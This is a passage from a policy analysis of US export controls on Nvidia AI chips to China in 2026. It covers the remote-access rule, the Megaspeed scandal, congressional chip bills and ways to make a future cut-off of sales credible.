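An administration won't necessarily revoke export licences just because little revenue is at stake. The records had embarrassed the government, and Nvidia had already stopped shipping, so revoking the licences would have meant little lost revenue. Bessent responded that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), so lost sales can't have been the main obstacle that week.

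The unused licences also let Beijing choose when the chips arrive, because the licences last for years and the chips in Hong Kong are a short drive from the mainland. If Beijing planned to break an agreement, it could first approve the imports, take delivery within weeks and then face a cut-off with several hundred thousand more H200s. Washington could still revoke the licences and order Nvidia to hold any stock it still owned, but it would have to notice the change in Chinese import policy and act before the breach.

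## Why did Washington tighten again in November 2026?

Washington tightened in November 2026 mainly because Chinese companies were renting chips abroad that they could not buy. Officials had been preparing a rule against this since at least August, and it probably came out when it did because of a scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a Singapore company. If Jefferies' forecast is right, the rule will cost Nvidia more than any earlier export control did. The administration issued it anyway, and kept it after Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, got his job back.

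### What the rule does

Until November, American export controls barely covered remote access to chips. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

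BIS kept part of that position by attaching the new control to the chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so it treats ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese. A data centre that takes on such customers after importing its chips needs a licence at that point. BIS will review applications case by case.

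"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H200s. Those would fill 95 of the usual eight-chip servers and cost about $18 million at $24,000 a chip. It takes only about 330 of the newer B200s to reach the limit, because each has a TPP of around 36,000. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.

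DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H200, so the same job would take around five months on 760 H200s. A Chinese company could still train a similar model below the threshold, but the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power. Running a finished model is easier than training one to spread across many small, unconnected sites. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If they do, they will want more H200s inside China, where Beijing has been rationing them.

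The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still can't freely rent large clusters to Chinese customers.

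BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption should preserve some of the revenue that data centres earn from companies such as ByteDance. It also makes the controls harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and the data centre operator has to know what its customer is using them for.

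Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also tightens checks on the factories that make and package advanced chips, and it formally repeals the AI diffusion framework. It does not cancel any licence to sell H200s to China.

### From Megaspeed to the rule

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected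 its sites and interviewed Alice Huang, an executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

So officials had suspected Megaspeed for about two years before it became a scandal. They had also begun work on remote access in general. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a rule that the administration was preparing in late August 2026 and might show to industry as soon as September. The administration had not issued it by the midterm elections on 3 November.

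On 13 November, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, publicly blamed the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. BIS filed the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump intervened. He had been away for eleven days.

### What the scandal explains

Huang's fall from favour can't explain why the rule exists. Officials were preparing it in August, when he still had influence with the president, and four days is too short to write a rule covering data centres, chip factories and exports to five countries.

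The scandal helps explain the timing. Around the time of the resignation, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that publishing the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The department was under attack for letting chips reach China, so it had good reason to publish a nearly finished rule quickly.

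Nvidia may also have been delaying the rule until then. There is no direct evidence of this, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly delayed action against suspected diverters for months, and Nvidia was in regular contact with him. If Nvidia was delaying the rule, the scandal removed that obstacle as well as giving Washington a reason to act.

The effect of the midterms is harder to separate from that of the scandal, because both put pressure on the administration in the same two weeks. The administration issued the rule thirteen days after the election, so it can't have been trying to win votes. More plausibly, it was preparing for hostile hearings. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and on the day Huang resigned, MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported that they were already investigating Nvidia's Chinese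 sales and the administration's licensing. Officials who expected to testify in January would want the rule finished by then so they wouldn't have to explain a delay.

But many Republicans wanted the rule too. The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. A Republican victory in November would probably not have ended the demand for action.

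### Security, and what it did not override

The security case for tighter controls had been building since before the scandal. Besides the chips that Chinese companies rented, Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China itself. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. BIS had licensed a similar number for China by May 2026.

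The breadth of the rule also suggests that officials were worried about more than Megaspeed. They could have dealt with one company by putting it on the Entity List. Instead, the rule covers Brazil, which is far from Megaspeed's data centres, and adds checks on chip factories that have little to do with the company.

Concerns other than security still limited the tightening. Earlier in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security had kept the affiliates rule suspended to preserve the trade truce with Beijing. The administration restricted chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, but it left alone the H200 licences for direct sales, which Trump had approved himself.

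Even so, Washington feared Beijing's reaction less than before. BIS filed the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. That day he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood "both sides of it". Lutnick had feared that measures against a few companies would start a trade war, yet the administration was now issuing a much broader rule. Perhaps officials expected Beijing to object less to limits on computing power in Malaysia than to a ban on shipments to China. If so, the rule is only partial evidence that Washington would risk retaliation by reimposing a ban on direct sales.

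### A rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

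The statement is odd enough to suggest a political purpose. Bessent and Lutnick were quarrelling in public, so it may have been meant to give Bessent the credit or to let the Commerce Department disown a rule that industry would dislike. It is also hard to reconcile with The Information's report that Commerce was finishing the rule, unless the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it and Commerce handled the last stages.

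If the statement is accurate, the people who wrote the rule worked outside the department where Nvidia had its closest ties. This probably made the rule harder to delay. They were not necessarily less open to commercial arguments, since Bessent had defended the H20 reversal in 2025 and described the ban as something to trade away.

The episode shows that a president who wants to reimpose controls in the future can bypass a reluctant commerce secretary. But the Treasury also negotiates with Beijing on trade, so it may be willing to bargain over the controls it writes.

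### How did the cost not stop it?

The middle of Jefferies' range is a loss of $53 billion. There is no tariff on rented chips, so with that loss and the invented numbers from the first section, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.3 × 53 + 4, or about $20 billion. The security gain is $12 billion, so by the inequality the government should not have acted.

The real government did act, so at least one of those numbers is wrong for this case, most likely the lost revenue. If other customers buy 80 per cent of the chips, Nvidia loses less than $11 billion and the right-hand side falls to about $7 billion. Officials had reason to expect this because Nvidia's other sales were growing fast. They may also have valued security at more than $12 billion, since rented chips supplied about a quarter of Chinese AI companies' computing power.

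The rule therefore tested whether Washington would impose a large cost on Nvidia when demand for chips exceeded supply, but not what it would do in a glut.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping the H200

On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Nvidia announced a halt to licensed Hopper shipments without saying why or for how long, AsiaOne reported.

Beijing's import policy explains the halt better than the rule, which did not require it because the licences for direct sales were still valid. With so many H200s already held up in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. The scandal may also have contributed, since a company facing questions about diversion would not have wanted publicity for another large delivery to China.

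If Beijing was the main cause, the halt is poor evidence of how hard Nvidia would resist an American cut-off, because Nvidia had few sales left to defend. Huang returned, but by early December no one had announced that shipments would resume. They might still resume if Chinese companies that can no longer rent large clusters abroad persuade Beijing to let in the chips from Hong Kong.

### Market value and China sales

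Reuters reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump and that its shares rose sharply that Monday. On Tuesday they fell by more than 7 per cent. Nvidia's sales to China had already stopped, so Trump's intervention suggests that he values the company for more than those sales.

Nvidia has about 24 billion shares. At an illustrative price of $200 each, a 7 per cent fall would erase roughly $340 billion of market value, about 140 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. Even if officials gave a dollar of lost market value only as much weight as one cent of direct cost, the fall would matter as much to them as $11 billion of lost sales does in the inequality.

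Officials have some reason to care about Nvidia's share price. Many Americans hold the stock in their retirement savings through index funds, and Trump often treats the stock market as a measure of his success. A high share price also helps the companies around Nvidia raise money for data centres.

But there is little evidence that Washington loosens export controls to protect Nvidia's share price. Trump may have wanted Huang back because he liked him or trusted his advice. If he did want to lift the shares, he tried to do it without changing the rule, and Washington made no concession after they fell the next day. Bessent's remark that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions may have been meant to reassure investors, but he could equally have been trying to protect the truce.

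The two days of trading are also hard to interpret. The initial rise suggests that investors thought Huang was good for the company. The fall may have been a reaction to lawmakers' calls for tighter controls, or it may have had nothing to do with Washington.

Nvidia's share price matters for reimposing controls only if cutting off chip sales to China would move it. Ending licensed H200 sales now should barely move it, because Nvidia has left them out of its forecasts. The November rule was a larger threat. Jefferies cut its price target by $50 a share, or about $1.2 trillion across the whole company, though the rule may account for only part of that cut.

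A joint AI project could make direct sales matter just as much. If Nvidia were selling $50 billion of chips a year to China, investors would count on the profits. A cut-off might then reduce Nvidia's market value by a tenth, or almost $500 billion at $200 a share. Washington would see that loss within a day, months before the missing sales appeared in Nvidia's accounts, even if the company later found other buyers. Washington may well depend more on Nvidia's market value than on its China sales, but the two become hard to separate once the sales are large.

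### Huang and Teter before Congress

On 1 December Jensen Huang answered questions from House members in private for nearly 12 hours. In his prepared statement he said that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, or that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

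Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, appeared the next day. According to the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). Teter also runs Nvidia's lobbying (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny*). He was therefore responsible both for persuading officials to allow sales and for stopping sales that broke the rules.

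Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also believed that Jensen Huang had withheld information from him. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Jensen Huang, according to *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony* (Dent, 2026).

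None of this proves that Huang misused his access. But Nvidia's influence has depended more on his arguments than on its spending, and officials have to trust him before they accept his claims about smuggling or Huawei. If they suspect that one of his requests was for a personal favour, they will examine the others more closely.

In the Senate, that trust was already low. At a public Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. Both statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. But the president's appointees, not senators,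 issue licences, and the president had just helped Huang get his job back.

### Will the rule soften?

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests raising the 12 million threshold and the treatment of linked data centres in comments. A higher threshold would be a concession that officials could easily present as technical. At 120 million, for example, a data centre could rent about 7,600 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence, more than three times the computing power DeepSeek used for V3.

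According to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia's first public response was to warn customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. That looks more like compliance than resistance, though the company may still object during the comment period.

Foreign governments may press harder. Stan (2026) reports in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that Josephine Teo, a Singapore minister, said her government was discussing the rule with American officials. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Singapore has also said it does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws. It could reasonably ask for an exemption from the five-country licence in return for stricter checks of its own. Such a deal would leave the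 limits on Chinese customers in place.

Nanos and colleagues argue that the old arrangement will not return, because suppliers and investors are already pulling away from business connected to China. This is Coate and Morris's reasoning in reverse. Companies that have spent money adapting to a restriction have less to gain from its removal, and a data centre that has replaced its Chinese tenants will not lobby hard to get them back. Such adaptation would take longer than the few weeks the rule had been in force by early December.

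BIS had not formally softened the rule by then, but it can weaken the rule without amending it. Under case-by-case review, it can approve most of the applications from data centres with Chinese customers, as it approved years of licences for Huawei's suppliers. The 17 February deadline will force BIS's first decisions on which data centres may keep their Chinese customers and whether to stop new chips going to those that carry on without a licence.

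## Can a law or an agreement commit Washington to reimposing controls?

A law could end chip sales automatically unless officials certified that China was keeping its side of a deal. Companies would then have to win a new decision to keep selling, whereas today they only have to delay a decision to stop. But officials would still have to judge whether China had complied, and Congress could change the law later, so the decision would remain partly political. The chip bills that Congress was preparing to pass in early December 2026 restrict future sales but don't require anyone to restore a control after a breach.

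### How Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced AI chips to China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, proposed it with Elizabeth Warren as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate passed the bill, including the amendment, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

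House and Senate negotiators then left it out of the final bill. Khawam (2026) says in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that they did so after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Jensen Huang told reporters at the Capitol that December that the act would harm the United States even more than the Biden administration's diffusion framework. Days later, Trump approved sales of the H200.

Nvidia's opponents included some of its largest customers. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the act, Microsoft publicly, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly supported it in private. All three buy or rent AI chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Microsoft alone spent twice as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia did, so money does not explain the result well. The White House's opposition probably mattered more, as it had in 2018, when negotiators dropped the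 Senate's ban on ZTE at the same stage.

The H200 rule contains a weaker version of the same idea, since exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition without Congress, which it could not have done with a law. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which fought the act, now endorses much the same principle. He told the Senate Banking Committee that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

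### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

Banks and Warren's next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to send the strongest chips to China. For a second group of chips, which includes the H200, the department would have to show Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the text Banks introduced in April, separates the groups at a total processing performance of 21,000, as the January rule does. It also bans any data-centre chip with a performance of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia couldn't design a new H200-class chip for China. The H20 falls below 4,800, but its fast memory would put it in the second group.

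In the House version, Congress could block a licence during the 30 days by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service described the House bill as requiring Congress to approve each licence, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January would let a sale go ahead unless Congress blocked it. The difference matters because the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If all senators voted, 34 could uphold the veto and let the sale proceed.

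The House took this procedure from arms sales, where it has existed since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, none of which blocked a sale. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

An informal check on arms sales is more effective. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a sale before formally notifying Congress, and it generally waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that this custom would extend to chips, because it depends on cooperation and the administration opposes the bill's underlying policy.

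Banks's April text relies on certifications and contains no special procedure for a disapproval vote. The certifications might obstruct sales more effectively than such a procedure would. The department would have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports China's military or intelligence services, and attach its analysis. Certifying this would be awkward for sales to Tencent and Alibaba, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. A determined official could still sign, but would have to defend the reasoning to the committees.

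The April text would also cancel every existing licence for these chips and require BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. This is the closest the bill comes to a cut-off, but it would happen only once, regardless of what China did, and the administration could end the freeze by submitting the strategy.

None of this amounts to a snapback. Suppose the department licenses 100,000 H200s, Congress lets the 30 days pass, and China breaks an AI agreement a year later. The act would give Congress a say over the next licence, but it would not revoke the one already in force or change what officials must do after a breach. In the decision rule, the act mainly lowers R, the revenue at stake, by blocking sales of the strongest chips and slowing sales of the rest.

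### Where the bills stand

The AI Overwatch Act passed in committee in the House by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills. In July the senators managing the defence bill for fiscal 2027 included both in their package of amendments, along with the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House passed its own defence bill the same month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

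House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three acts in the final bill. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, was the last lawmaker who had to approve, and he did so on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not signalled his support before. By 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, and the bill still needed a vote in each chamber and the president's signature. It was unclear whether the text would include the House's disapproval vote.

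Khawam describes about a dozen conservative influencers who posted strikingly similar attacks on the Overwatch Act within two days in January, two with the same typo. Nobody has shown who organised the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, agreed with a post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. In November, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave the chip measures out of the NDAA to protect the industry.

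Opponents seem to have won at least one concession. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Banks's website, the senators' package shortened the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban will end in June 2028, while he is still in office. A two-year ban would have lasted until December 2028, a few weeks before his successor takes over.

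The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* (2026) objects that the act would add legislative gridlock to already complicated rules. This is a fair concern for a deal with China, because if Congress could hold up chips that Washington had promised, Beijing would have less reason to keep its own promises.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and signal-based location checks.

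A signal check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip hadn't gone to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

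Such checks would raise S, the security gain from a cut-off, because fewer smuggled chips would replace the licensed ones. They would also give officials better evidence of suspected diversion. But they show where a chip is, not what it is computing, so they would miss a breach inside an approved data centre. Industry could also weaken the act while the department writes the detailed rules. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, complains that periodic inspections would give smugglers time to move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrive. She also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

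### How the Iran snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally that would have taken a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Resolution 2231 turned the vote around:

1. A state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
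3. If it didn't pass one, the old sanctions returned.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, so Iran's supporters on the Security Council could not block their return.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

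The reliability of an automatic penalty depends on the governments that can trigger it. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked once it was successfully triggered, but that took six years. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the UN Security Council said it had lost the right to do so by leaving. The three European governments hoped for a negotiated solution and waited until seven weeks before the clause was due to expire.

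An agreement with China could copy the clause, but it would mostly allow Washington to reimpose controls rather than require it to, because China would not complain if its own breach went unpunished. Beijing would still find it harder to justify retaliation if it had accepted in advance that breaking the agreement would mean losing the chips, so C might fall.

To bind itself, Washington would need a domestic law that reversed the default in the same way. Congress has passed laws like this before. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, American aid and arms sales to Pakistan would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this, despite growing doubts, while they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, Bush declined to certify. The aid stopped,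 and the United States later withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for. The law eventually forced a cut-off that hurt an American manufacturer, but only once a cut-off would do less harm to American foreign policy.

In a separate 2015 law, Congress also gave itself a fast way to restore American sanctions on Iran. It had 60 days to use it after Trump refused to certify the nuclear deal in October 2017, but did not. Making a vote easier to hold therefore doesn't help much if few members want one.

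### Boeing and Airbus

After the nuclear deal with Iran, Boeing agreed to sell 110 aircraft to two Iranian airlines for about $20 billion at list prices. Airbus agreed to sell 100 to Iran Air for a similar sum, and needed American licences because its aircraft contain many American parts. Trump left the deal in May 2018, and his treasury secretary said the government would revoke the licences. Airbus had delivered three aircraft and Boeing had delivered none.

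This is good evidence that a large order book does not stop a president who wants to cut off a country, but weaker evidence about a president who is reluctant to do so. Trump had campaigned against the deal, which his predecessor had signed, whereas a president who negotiated an AI project with Beijing might not want to admit that it had failed.

Boeing also had less at stake than the list price of the orders suggests. Airlines usually pay well below list price, and Boeing would have delivered the aircraft over about a decade. If it had received half the list price, the orders would have been worth about $1 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of its revenue. It had other customers waiting and had told investors that its production plans did not depend on Iran. Iran also had no leverage comparable to China's hold on rare earths. The case is therefore a good comparison for today's H200 sales,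 but not for a trade of $50 billion a year.

The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal also set a bad precedent, because international inspectors were still reporting at the time that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Beijing has reason to worry that a new president could cut off its supply of chips even if it complies with an agreement.

### Keeping the stake small

Washington could also design the trade so that a cut-off would cost less. The designs below are extrapolations from the decision rule and other trades, because none of the bills above applies them to an AI agreement with China.

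Licences now last four years, but they could be made to expire much sooner. If they lasted 90 days and sales were $20 billion a year, chipmakers would have at most about $5 billion of licensed sales outstanding at any time. They would also have less reason to invest in the trade and so, by Coate and Morris's reasoning, would fight less hard to keep it. But officials can keep renewing a short licence, as BIS did with Huawei's, or move a deadline, as it did with the affiliates rule. Expiry would commit the government only if a law set the date and required a finding, before each renewal, that China had complied.

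A cap on sales volume would directly limit R. With the invented numbers from the first section, both the threat and the assurance are credible when revenue is between about $3.6 billion and $14.5 billion a year. A cap of $10 billion would fall inside that range and allow about 400,000 H200s a year at $24,000 each. The cap in the H200 rule is tied to American sales, so it could rise far above that level for a popular chip. Companies would press for a higher cap each year, and each increase might look harmless. Congress could make increases harder by writing the cap into law.

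The most promising design is to supply chips to a monitored project instead of an open market. An American company would own the chips and run them in a data centre outside China, and Chinese researchers would use them over a network. Suppose the project installed 400,000 chips a year for three years. Switching off access would deprive China of all 1.2 million chips within minutes, whereas if they had been sold to China, a ban on further sales would leave them there. S would therefore be much larger. R would be small while chips are scarce, because the owner could soon rent them to somebody else.

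The April text of the Overwatch Act offers a partial model. It would exempt trusted American companies from some licensing if they kept ownership and control of chips abroad, but the exemption would not apply in China. Beijing might refuse such terms because they would make it depend on the United States every day. The cloud companies running such an arrangement would also become a new lobby for keeping it open.

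Contracts could state that deliveries end without compensation if Washington declares a breach. Chipmakers would then have a reason to leave revenue from those deliveries out of their forecasts, as Nvidia already does with the H200, and a cut-off would shock investors less. But a warning is weak by itself, because companies that expect to win an exemption would invest anyway, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them.

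Fully compensating chipmakers would make a cut-off harder. Nvidia earns about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue, so replacing its lost profit would cost the government about 75 cents for each dollar of lost sales. With w at 0.3, officials weigh the same loss at only 30 cents, so compensation would be a greater burden to them than the company's complaint.

A narrower fund might work, in which the government saved its tariff income to buy chips that a cut-off left unsold. Sales of $20 billion a year would provide up to $5 billion annually, slightly more than Nvidia wrote off after the H20 ban. Officials would also stop treating the tariff as income for other purposes.

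The American grain embargo of 1980 shows that compensation may not be enough to keep trade controls in place. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter blocked the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain, and his government took over exporters' contracts to soften the loss. Farmers still hated the embargo, and President Reagan lifted it in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Later that year Congress required payments to farmers if a president again embargoed only farm goods, which made another such embargo more expensive for the government.

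### When the trigger is too easy to pull

Most of these designs make a cut-off more likely after a breach, but some also make it more likely when China has complied. Let V be the value of the chips to China and D its gain from breaking the agreement. Let q be the chance that it loses the chips if it breaks the agreement, and p the chance that it loses them anyway. China does better by complying only if

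(q − p)V > D.

Suppose V is 20 and D is 8, in invented units. If q is 0.7 and p is 0.1, the left-hand side is 12, which is more than D, so China complies. Now suppose Congress lets any one of several officials end the sales on suspicion alone, which raises q to 0.9 but also raises p to 0.6. The left-hand side falls to 6, which is less than D, so China does better by breaking the agreement, even though Washington has become more likely to punish a violation.

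Short licences, annual certifications and congressional review can all raise p, since each gives opponents of the deal regular chances to end it. The law could reduce that risk by defining a breach narrowly and requiring evidence from the project's own monitors. It could also give China a few weeks to respond, as the Iran deal's dispute procedure did. These safeguards would also give chipmakers time to lobby, so the law should impose a cut-off at the deadline unless officials certify that China has fixed the breach.
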